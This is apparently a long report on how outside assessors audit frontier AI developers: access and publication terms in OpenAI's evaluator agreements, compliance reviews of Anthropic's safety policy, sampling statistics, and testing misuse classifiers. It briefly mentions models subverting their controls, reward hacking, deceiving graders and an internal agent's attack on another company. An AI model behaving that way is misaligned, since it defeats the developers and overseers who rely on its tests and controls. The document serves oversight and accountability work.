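In 2025, OpenAI by default gave assessors models that were ready or nearly ready for public release. When a test needed more access, OpenAI provided early versions, models with fewer safeguards, or the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before answering.

An assessor can sometimes do useful work with documents alone. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone could download and modify, it retrained copies to see how dangerous an attacker could make them. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. Few outsiders could have repeated such expensive experiments, so reviewing OpenAI's method was sensible. But the review was limited because OpenAI's guidelines determined which recommendations were in scope.

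Embedded evaluators are supposed to see much more. Anthropic plans to let its evaluators watch models develop during training, follow deployment decisions, speak directly to employees and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, but it says many details are still open. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, likewise promised "employee-like access" in September. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November are considerably narrower.

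| Assessor | What it will examine | Access and time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months, with training data, checkpoints (saved intermediate versions of a model) and monitoring records | Agreed models, periods and claims; OpenAI chooses the staff contacts |
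| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its own tests missed | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records; METR sets its own priorities within the run | One training run; a second assessment still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests | No publication of results on internal-only models |
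| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers on site with Goodfire's own tools | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

METR will examine reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model by rewarding good results, and the model may learn to get the reward in unintended ways. METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". Transluce plans a longer follow-up in early 2027, which would include how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model.

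Some critics think the agreements break Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, defended the arrangement, saying it gives deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims. The company also said that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

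Both descriptions can be accurate, because a researcher can have deep access to one training run and none to the rest of the company. Whether that access is enough depends on the claim being assessed. It could be plenty for checking whether one model learned to deceive its graders. But an assessor confined to an agreed set of models and records can easily miss a problem elsewhere, such as the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, which may well be right, but Altman's pledge went further than the accord.

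Developers have reasons to limit access. Every extra person who can read source code or handle unreleased models could leak them, and an attacker may find a small nonprofit easier to break into than a large developer. Having assessors work on site reduces these risks. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, where they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. Precautions like these allow a developer to safely show an assessor more than it could send to her office.

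Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI withhold information on grounds of security risk, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it was unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). The promise is welcome but hard to enforce, since almost anything inside an AI company could count as intellectual property, and only OpenAI knows its real reason for withholding something.

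Transluce has a more practical protection. It can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

The scope of an assessment can also shrink after the parties sign. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had accused OpenAI of treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If the report is right, Apollo may be unable to reach a conclusion on some of the claims it set out to test. An accountant in that position would have to consider a disclaimer of conclusion, and Apollo could do much the same by naming the questions it could not assess.

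An assessor who visits for six weeks sees a small part of a year in which a developer may release several models, and staff know when the assessor will leave. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It suggests that assessors start with how a developer monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. A permanent team would see more, but its members might grow too friendly with the people they assess. Accounting firms address this by rotating the partners who lead an audit, and developers could rotate evaluators too.

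### Whether employees can speak freely

Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved. It can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, but OpenAI makes the selection. The assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation if any other employee approaches them. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't yet approved.

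Apollo also can't publish what it learned from an employee unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls an attestation. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

A good argument for attestation is that an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a formal statement makes the company answerable for the facts. But to get an attestation, the assessor has to tell the company what she has heard, and in a small team the company may easily guess who told her.

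The alleged oral approval at the developer with 40 internal deployments shows what the assessor could lose if the company restricts her access. If she can speak to anyone and read internal messages, she can ask the engineer who launched the model about the approval and check what the team wrote that day. If the company lets her speak only to the safety officer and the head of research, she may hear the same explanation twice from people who both have a reason to defend it. She may also never learn of a deployment missing from the list that the engineer would have mentioned.

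This problem became more urgent in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information in connection with an outside safety collaboration, according to thezvi, who takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

The three researchers argue that the terms of the new assessments are a retreat from Altman's pledge and make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI that same week over small improvements in access. Balesni asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all, given Altman's public promise, and got no good answer.

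Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had told them they could share. A company is entitled to enforce confidentiality, and an employee who helps an assessor could still disclose something that has no bearing on safety. But the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking to assessors even if they were justified, because those employees don't know exactly what they are allowed to share either. If an assessor interviews ten people and hears no complaints, some of them may have kept quiet because they were afraid for their jobs.

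An OpenAI policy prohibits retaliation against employees who raise concerns and confirms their right to report to government agencies, including the California attorney general's office. A private assessor isn't a government agency, so that right doesn't obviously cover a conversation with Apollo or METR. Developers could remove much of this uncertainty with a written notice telling all staff that answering a named assessor's questions truthfully doesn't breach their duty of confidentiality. The notice should also list any topics that remain off limits.

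### Confidentiality and the right to publish

Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing their research. The company's confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work product and the terms of the contract, so assessors needed permission even to describe the restrictions they worked under. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it let several organisations publish. In one of the excerpts, confidentiality expired after two years except for trade secrets, but by then a developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

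METR opened its 2025 review of gpt-oss by noting that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI had to approve the text. Readers can take this into account, but they can't tell what METR would have written without those restrictions.

The July pilot had stricter disclosure terms. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it. CNA reported that the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, unlike in some earlier work. They expected more transparency in future evaluations.

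The November agreements are better for readers. Transluce has editorial control over its report. OpenAI receives it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, but Transluce may say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo Research will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency", and regards OpenAI's agreement to this as essential.

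Such a right lets readers see which conclusions have published evidence and which they have to take on trust, but it doesn't let them check the ones without evidence. If Apollo writes that training didn't encourage a model to subvert its controls, and OpenAI has removed the supporting data, other researchers can't repeat the analysis.

The most serious restriction in Transluce's agreement is that Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use but can't publish results about it. Developers understandably don't want to reveal the abilities of unreleased products to competitors, but some of the most pressing risks come from models inside the company, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Under these terms, the public could read a reassuring report on released models while a worrying result on an internal one stayed confidential.

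OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings, so Transluce can at least inform a body with the power to halt a release. Transluce takes a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, and can then escalate it to executives and the committee, or raise it with the committee directly. The committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, has more distance from the researchers under assessment than an executive would, but it still belongs to the organisation that wants the redaction. An outside arbitrator with the necessary security clearance would be more credible, especially if she had to decide within a fixed time.

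OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, include time to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security weakness that an attacker could use, and researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the maker about 90 days to repair them. It makes much less sense for a finding that a company skipped an approval, since publishing that wouldn't help an attacker. Separately from any rules on redaction, a contract should set a maximum delay and allow it only for findings that would be dangerous to publish.

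The assessor should also get time to test the developer's fixes. After the July pilot, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. The evaluators hadn't verified the patches when they published their findings, so readers had only OpenAI's word that the problems were fixed.

### Reporting a danger before the work is finished

An assessor may find something that can't wait for the final report, such as an agent attacking another company's systems. She would normally tell the developer first, because it can act fastest and may be able to correct a misunderstanding. But the developer may disagree about the danger or want to keep it quiet. In the Hugging Face case, the people who most needed a warning were outside OpenAI.

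Anthropic says that embedded evaluators can report incidents, and GovAI calls for clear ways to escalate concerns. The contract needs to specify who receives such a report, how long they have to respond, and when the assessor may go to a regulator or to the victims. One of OpenAI's 2025 excerpts allowed disclosures required by law or court order, provided the assessor tried to limit them, but did not mention voluntary warnings to the authorities. Whistleblower laws might protect an assessor who gave such a warning, but the assessor shouldn't have to work that out during an emergency.

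These rights are worth little if the developer can end the appointment as soon as the assessor uses them. American listed companies must disclose when their auditor resigns or they dismiss it, and the auditor must state whether it agrees with the company's account. AI developers could write the same rule into their contracts with assessors at almost no cost. It would also help when a developer quietly doesn't renew an inconvenient assessor's contract.

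### Terms to look for in the contract

Readers will rarely see the whole contract, but a good report describes its main terms. Transluce will do this using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. These are the terms worth looking for:

- The claims, models, systems and dates in scope, and who can change them.
- The number of assessors, their time on site, and the grounds on which the developer can reject someone.
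- Who chose and paid the assessor, what free computing or other benefits it received, and what other business the two have together.
- The assessor's right to publish every request for access that the developer refused.
- Permission for any employee to speak to the assessor in private without risking their job.
- The assessor's right to publish without the developer's approval, apart from redactions on stated grounds.
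- The assessor's right to disclose that redactions exist and how they affect the conclusions, and a way to dispute them before someone outside the company.
- A maximum delay before publication.
- The assessor's right to warn the board, a regulator or people in danger.
- A public explanation from both sides if the appointment ends early.

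## Testing whether the company followed its own procedures

The assessor can start by checking whether the developer did what it promised in its safety framework, since this is the easiest claim to check. She first needs to turn the framework's sentences into criteria that two competent people would apply in the same way. Some sentences are already precise enough, some need a definition, and some will remain matters of opinion however carefully she words them.

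### Turning promises into criteria

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy is a good test case because it mixes exact deadlines with very general aims. An assessor should first set aside the sentences that don't promise anything. Anthropic calls the targets in its safety roadmap "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and says it will "work toward" comprehensive outside review of its risk reports. Missing such a goal isn't a breach, but the assessor can report how much of the document consists of these goals.

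She can then sort the actual commitments by how much work they need.

| Testable as written | Testable once defined | Matters of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a risk report every three to six months | "Promptly" send each approved risk report to the board and the Trust | Require a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained, if Anthropic clearly leads with a highly capable model |
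| Set the report's coverage date no more than 30 days before publication | "Regularly" review its own implementation of the policy | Make a "strong attempt" to keep lasting changes in safeguards from significantly raising the risk |
| Give the full report to at least 200 employees | Discuss "noteworthy" departures from the safeguards it described | Publish an analysis when a new public model is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed |
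| Update the board every quarter on reports of possible breaches | Commission an outside compliance review "approximately" every year | Acknowledge when a model poses "significant" risks in absolute terms |

Testing the left-hand column mostly means comparing dates and counting. Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026, less than six months after the requirement took effect on 24 February, so it met that deadline. The assessor still has to interpret the wording sensibly. A report published after two months would breach "every 3-6 months" if the phrase were taken literally, but nobody who relies on the policy would mind getting one early.

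Some deadlines start only when the company reaches a decision. Anthropic, for example, must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model could pose significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed in public. A team can therefore delay the deadline by delaying the determination, and an assessor who checks only the 30 days would miss this. The assessor should also look for the first test result or message that raised the question, and report how long the company took to answer it.

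For items in the right-hand column, she can check only the steps around the judgement. She can check whether someone wrote the argument down, whether internal critics read it and whether the right people approved it before the company went ahead. A reviewer of the risk itself would have to judge whether the argument was strong. The same limit applies to checking OpenAI's rule against deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level.

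Developers also make promises outside their frameworks. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, although it had determined that the model didn't cross the threshold at which its policy required such an analysis. An assessor who tested only against the policy would therefore have had no reason to check that the report existed.

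### A definition for "promptly"

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must "promptly" send each risk report they approve to the board and the Trust. An assessor could propose this wording instead: "Within five working days of the later of the two approvals, every director and trustee receives the full report, the written decisions and all internal feedback on the draft."

To test it, she would need:

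- the time of each approval, as the approval system recorded it
- a list of the directors and trustees on that date
- the delivery log of the system that distributes board papers
- the critics' original comments, to compare with what the board received

The comparison in the last item may be the most valuable, because a package that arrived the next morning without its harshest criticism would still pass a test that checked only dates.

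The five-day limit is a choice, but the policy offers some guidance. When a risk report requires a full external review, Anthropic must send it to the reviewers within one week of submitting it to the board and the Trust. A much longer delay in informing the board itself would be hard to call prompt. The policy also uses "promptly" for investigating employees' reports and for telling the board about a confirmed breach with a material safety risk. Five days would be far too long for some of these breaches, so each use of the word needs its own limit.

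The developer should adopt the definition before the review period starts. If the assessor writes it afterwards, the developer can fairly object that it never promised five days. The assessor can then report the actual number of days and let readers decide whether that was prompt.

### Design choices for a compliance review

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Aidan Homewood and 13 colleagues, 2025) sets out the main decisions for a company commissioning its first review. It covers only whether a company follows its framework. A separate "adequacy review" would assess whether the framework is good enough.

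The paper compares six kinds of firm that could do the review. It rates the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) highly on compliance work and confidentiality, but low on knowledge of AI. Evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research know AI but have no experience of compliance reviews. Law firms are good at interviews and internal investigations, and legal privilege may protect their findings, which encourages candour but could also keep the findings from the public. Homewood and colleagues suggest hiring an accounting firm with an evaluation group as its subcontractor. That seems sensible, provided one firm remains answerable for the conclusion.

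The next choice is what information the reviewer sees. The paper sorts sources into four tiers. For the developer with 40 internal deployments, *structural* sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, would confirm that the company has a safety officer. *Procedural* sources, such as approval emails, would reveal the late approval. From *operational* sources, such as staff interviews, the reviewer could learn what teams do when they are in a hurry. In *technical* sources, such as system logs, the reviewer could find a launch that nobody had recorded anywhere else.

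The company also has to choose a standard for measuring compliance. A reviewer can grade the framework's sentences directly, which takes little work and is easy for outsiders to follow, but leaves a lot to interpretation. Or the company can translate each commitment into an objective with several controls. In the paper's example, the objective is that a safety case (the structured argument that a model is safe enough to use) stays accurate after release. The controls include naming two staff members to monitor the case, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. A reviewer can answer yes or no for each control. But the safety case could be out of date even if all the meetings took place, so the reviewer should also ask whether the controls are enough to achieve the objective.

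A more elaborate option is to grade each process on a five-level maturity scale, from "reactive" to "optimized". The authors think this is probably more than a compliance review needs, because the company would have to define several levels when only one of them counts as compliance.

The paper combines the options into three packages.

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
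| Reviewer | Accounting firm | Accounting firm and evaluation group | Accounting firm and several specialists |
| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Standard | The framework's own sentences | A short list of controls | A detailed set of controls |
| Public disclosure | That the review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
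| If the company fails | No delay to its plans | Delay certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay certain actions until it complies in more key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The paper describes the first two packages as within reach for a leading developer's first review. The minimalist one would give outsiders little assurance, though, because the accounting firm would read little more than organisation charts, board minutes and statements from management. A company that wants to start small would do better to test a few important commitments properly and say which ones.

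Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance partly because people work more carefully when they expect an audit. Employees may also tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. The evidence for both effects comes from other industries, but there is no obvious reason why AI companies would differ. Some developers judge the risk from their own models by comparison with what others have released, so a review that reassures them that a rival has kept its safeguards could also make them less willing to drop their own.

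Bringing in an outside reviewer can create security risks. One study found 247 security incidents caused through third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A review also takes up the time of managers, lawyers and safety staff, and it can reach the wrong conclusion. Wrongly clearing the company creates false confidence, while wrongly finding a breach brings the company undeserved bad publicity.

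Legal risk may be the hardest of these problems to manage. A review that shows a company knew about a danger and did nothing could help someone suing it for negligence. Now that California is suing OpenAI over its safety practices, a developer's lawyers have a reason to limit what reviewers write down. The company can reduce the temptation by agreeing on the scope and form of the report before anyone knows the results.

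### Anthropic's yearly outside review

Anthropic's policy commits the company to a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer would check that a risk report came out on time, that internal critics gave their views and that the right people approved it, but not whether its conclusions were correct. The February 2026 report could therefore pass the review in full, even though METR found its evidence on automated research inadequate.

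The wording gives Anthropic a lot of discretion. It doesn't specify which commitments are the "main" ones, so the company could leave out an awkward one. It requires the company to "commission" a review, but not to publish the result, the scope or the reviewer's name. By contrast, under its rules for a full external review of a risk report, the company asks the reviewer for a written report that becomes public.

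By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to compliance reviews, according to Homewood and colleagues. On a yearly schedule, Anthropic should have commissioned at least one by now, but no result appears to be public. Keeping the result private isn't a breach, and a private review may well have been useful to the board. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has kept its commitment to be reviewed. A one-page statement giving the reviewer, the period covered, the commitments tested and the number of exceptions would answer most of their questions without revealing anything dangerous.

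According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and METR will publish its risk assessments. With that access, the team could also check whether Anthropic followed its approval procedures and met its deadlines, but a risk assessment doesn't have to cover this.

### Asking, inspecting, watching and repeating

Auditors test a procedure by asking people about it, inspecting its records, watching it happen and repeating it themselves. The tests become more expensive in roughly that order, and the cheaper ones help auditors decide where to use the others.

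*Inquiry* means asking employees how the procedure works in practice. At the developer with 40 deployments, the assessor asks the safety officer how requests arrive, who decides when the officer is away and which launches were urgent. She puts the same questions to an engineer in private. If the engineer mentions that people sometimes approve launches in conversation, she knows that some written approvals may not exist. Answers alone prove little, because employees may fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything or stand to gain financially from a launch.

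For *inspection*, she compares the approvals with the launch record, using the times that the computer system logged, since anyone can type an earlier date into a form. She needs to start from the launches and look for each one's approval, preferably using server logs that the research team can't edit. If she started from the 39 approvals, she would find the late approval but miss the launch that had none.

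Inspection can also show that people follow a procedure only as a formality. Suppose the officer approved a model two minutes after receiving a 90-page evaluation report. If the framework requires only approval before launch, the developer complied, so the assessor can't call this an exception. She should still tell the board about it.

*Observation* is most useful for checking things that leave few records, such as whether anyone at an approval meeting challenges the research team. The assessor might attend the meeting, or follow a single request from start to finish, which auditors call a walkthrough. People tend to be more careful while someone is watching, so she will probably see the procedure at its best. She also cannot learn from observation whether staff followed the procedure over the previous six months.

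*Re-performance* means carrying out the step again. With the security team's permission, the assessor could try to launch a harmless test model without approval. If the launch succeeds, the 38 good records show only that most teams followed the procedure. She could also take a model's saved answers from a capability test, score them herself and compare the result with the company's reported score. Running the whole test again would cost far more, but may be worth it if a release depended on the result.

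The assessor needs several of these tests to check the alleged oral approval. The officer's account is evidence from inquiry. Messages from that day might confirm it, and trying to launch the test model would show whether a team could have gone ahead without approval. If no message mentions the conversation, the assessor should report that she couldn't establish whether it took place. She shouldn't conclude that the officer is lying, or that the approval probably happened because the officer seems honest.

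### Why auditors test every release but only some access grants

A developer may release only a few major models a year. The assessor should test every one of these releases, because each is different and a single release without approval could matter more than anything else she finds.

The same is true of the 40 deployments. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two exceptions, she would have to check 31 deployments chosen at random. If there were only one, she would need to check 38, so she might as well check all 40.

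Developers often grant employees access to restricted systems, and usually do it in the same way. Suppose a developer granted access 3,000 times in a year and a manager had to approve every grant. Reading all 3,000 requests would take weeks, so the assessor draws a random sample.

To see how large the sample should be, suppose that 5% of the grants had no approval. A grant picked at random would then have a 95% chance of having approval. The chance that two grants both have it is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and the chance that 59 all have it is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. So if 5% or more of the grants lacked approval, the assessor would have less than a 5% chance of drawing 59 approved ones. If all 59 grants in her sample have approval, she can state with 95% confidence that the exception rate is below 5%.

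To reach the same conclusion even if she finds one exception, she needs a larger sample. With 93 grants and a true exception rate of 5%, the chance of finding no exceptions is about 0.8% and the chance of finding exactly one is about 4.1%, for a total of just under 5%.

| Random items tested | Exceptions found | With 95% confidence, the exception rate is below about |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 11% |
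| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 59 | 1 | 8% |
| 93 | 1 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

If a random sample of 25 cases shows no departures from procedure, the assessor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the departure rate is below about 11%. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 25 would contain no departures 28% of the time.

The assessor has to choose her plan before she sees the results. Suppose she tests 59 grants, finds one exception, tests another 34 and finds no more. Her total of one exception in 93 matches the fourth row of the table, but she has given herself two chances to pass the company, so the risk of wrongly accepting a 5% exception rate rises to about 7.5%.

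The arithmetic also holds only if she picks at random from a complete list. If the developer chooses the items, the percentages are meaningless. Even a random sample can include too few items from one part of the company. If a neglected platform accounts for 5% of the grants, a sample of 59 will include about three from it, far too few to show whether its managers followed the rule. She should sample such a platform separately.

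Even a properly drawn sample may not provide enough assurance. An exception rate just under 5% still means almost 150 unapproved grants out of 3,000. That might be tolerable for a shared calendar, but a single unapproved grant could be enough for someone to steal model weights. For the most sensitive systems, the assessor should use software to match every grant to its approval and reserve sampling for questions that need human judgment, such as whether the stated reason justified the access.

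### How serious an exception is

An exception shows that the developer's conduct differed from its promise, but the assessor still has to decide how serious the difference is. The four lapses that Anthropic reported in October 2024, after its first year under its policy, are good cases to practice on. The grades in the last column are suggestions, and some are harsher than Anthropic's own.

| Requirement | What happened | What Anthropic did | A reasonable grade |
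|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate models every three months | It finished the latest round three days late | Extended the interval to six months | Minor |
| Test autonomy with the tasks named in the policy | It used other tasks, which it thought were better, without updating the policy | Clarified the wording | Unclear rule, and minor if the new tasks were at least as demanding |
| Draw out the model's full ability in tests | Some tests lacked basic techniques | Began tracking such gaps | Possibly serious until someone repeats the tests |
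| Show a sixfold safety buffer for future scaling | Tests in one field weren't explicitly designed to show it | Replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates | Serious, because the company couldn't do what it had promised |

The delay was only three days, about 3% of a three-month interval, but an assessor would still check what happened during that time. The delay would be much more serious if the company had released a more capable model while the evaluation was overdue.

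The missing techniques included letting the model reason before it answers and taking the best of several attempts, both of which can raise a model's score. The assessor could repeat the affected tests with these techniques included. If the scores barely changed, she could grade the lapse as minor. If a score crossed a danger threshold, the company would have based its decision on a score that was too low.

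Anthropic had promised a buffer that nobody knew how to deliver. It admitted that its methods couldn't confidently predict how far a model was from a dangerous level of ability, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure from the revised policy. It also dropped a rule about using 1% of computing power to draw out a model's ability, reasoning that specific methods go out of date. Both changes are defensible, since an honest estimate is better than a precise rule that doesn't measure anything real. But an assessor who came back a year later would no longer find an exception, even if the company was still testing in exactly the same way.

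A later dispute concerned a promise that Anthropic withdrew. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the first policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. In May 2025, Anthropic still presented its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed that unconditional promise in February 2026. According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company cited the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation.

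In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

An assessor would first check whether Anthropic trained or deployed any model in breach of the old promise while it was in force. She would then check whether the company followed its own rules for amendments, which now require the board to approve changes after consulting the Trust. If Anthropic passes both tests, there is no exception to report. That result wouldn't address thezvi's complaint that the company withdrew the promise at all. Her report should therefore list the withdrawal, with its date and the old wording, even if she finds that Anthropic complied with every version of the policy.

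### Changing the framework before the review

A developer that expects to fail a test can change the rule first, and an assessor may be unable to distinguish this from a change made for good reasons that happens to come at a convenient time.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to its security standard for more dangerous models. The footnote had excused the company from defending against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the amendment extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. The company argued that the weapons threat it had in mind would require many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeated its filters than from theft. That may be right, but a reviewer who arrived in June and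 read only the new footnote wouldn't have known that the company had recently narrowed the standard.

Anthropic had also dropped a commitment that March to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had developed models at the current one. It explained that capability thresholds don't fall naturally into levels, and promised instead to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Other amendments have made the policy stricter. Since July 2026, for instance, the company has had to disclose every redaction in the public version of a risk report.

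The best protection is to test each event against the version of the policy in force that day. For the February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to share the unredacted text with all staff who had regular clearance. By August, the rule required sharing it with only 200 employees. If more than 200 people had clearance in February and the company had sent that month's report to exactly 200 of them, it would have broken its policy. An assessor who applied the August version to the whole year would miss the breach.

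An assessor also needs the old wording of Anthropic's policies and goals, which the company makes fairly easy to find. Its August risk report includes a section on policy changes since the previous report, and the company archives its roadmap goals with the date it set them. The archived goal on finding ways around the company's filters covered both the chemical and biological weapons filters. When Anthropic marked the goal as completed in October, it described a comparison with outside hackers' attacks on the biological weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September. An assessor could ask what evidence there was for the chemical weapons filters.

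A company can also change what a rule requires of staff without amending it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", and could decide, for example, that "promptly" means within a month. The assessor should ask for every written interpretation and its date, and should report any that the officer wrote only after the company had missed a deadline.

### Full compliance with a weak framework

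A developer can comply fully with a safety framework that is inadequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated twelve companies' frameworks against risk-management criteria and gave them scores between 8% and 35%. The highest-scoring company could therefore get a perfect result in a compliance review even though its framework earned about a third of the available marks.

The scores have limits. Some of the criteria come from industries that have had decades to learn how their systems fail, and may not suit AI developers. A careful company with a short framework might also score badly. And the study appeared in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so at least Anthropic's score is for an old version. But the method alone is unlikely to explain the low scores across all twelve companies. The study also suggests an improvement for each criterion, which makes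 it useful to anyone revising a framework.

A company with 60 precise commitments will probably have a few exceptions, while one with six vague commitments may have none. Readers who compare only the number of exceptions will prefer the wrong company. The assessor can make the comparison fairer by publishing how many commitments she tested and which major risks had no commitment, in addition to listing the commitments that were too vague to test.

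Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, says that the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the law is weaker than its voluntary policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployments. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defends having both as a matter of flexibility.

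## Testing whether safeguards work as claimed

To test a company's safeguards, an assessor first needs a claim that evidence could contradict. "We have robust protections against misuse" is too vague. A developer could instead state, "Since 1 January, our classifier has blocked at least 99% of requests for help with biological weapons on all our products." The assessor can test that claim once the developer has defined which requests count.

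### How to test a misuse classifier

The 99% figure is mostly a claim about design effectiveness, because the developer probably got it by testing the classifier under controlled conditions. "Since 1 January" and "on all our products" are claims about operating effectiveness, which need evidence from the live service.

| The assessor's work | Would the classifier work as designed? | Did it work throughout the period? |
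|---|---|---|
| Inspect | The definition of a dangerous request, the test questions and the score at which the classifier blocks | A complete list of products, with the settings, change records and logs for each |
| Re-run | The developer's own test, on the same version and with the same scoring | The developer's own monitoring checks, on dates the assessor picks |
| Test afresh | New requests and attacks that the developer hasn't seen | Harmless test phrases that the classifier should block, entered without warning on each product |

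The assessor checks the definition for requests the developer left out. A classifier could block 99% of blunt questions but far fewer of those a trained biologist would phrase as ordinary research. She also checks which version of the classifier was tested. If the developer retrained it in March, a test from January is weak evidence of how it performs in April.

The developer can make live checks possible by programming the classifier to block a meaningless phrase that only a few people know. The assessor then enters the phrase in each product on days she chooses. If she gets an ordinary answer, the classifier is off or disconnected there. This test could have exposed the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms within a day, though it wouldn't have shown whether those filters could stop a real attacker.

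The assessor needs to test harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a classifier that blocked everything would catch 100% of the harmful requests. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would interrupt 10,000 of them. The developer would then be under pressure to make the classifier less sensitive, so the assessor should report the rates of both missed harmful requests and false alarms at the sensitivity setting customers get.

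Some systems check conversations in stages. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models use a fast classifier to flag conversations about hacking or biology, and a second AI model then decides whether a response breaks the rules. An assessor should test such stages together. If the first stage flagged 98% of dangerous conversations and the second blocked 95% of those it received, the system would stop only about 93%.

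### Repeating the developer's tests or designing new ones

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, published a report in August 2025 on what outside assessments can do. In *confirmation*, the assessor examines how the developer tested its safeguards and whether the results support the developer's conclusions. In *robustness* assessments, the assessor tests the safeguards with their own methods, including attacks. In *supplementation*, the assessor provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

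Supplementation can greatly improve a developer's tests, but an expert who helped write a test can't also serve as an independent check on it.

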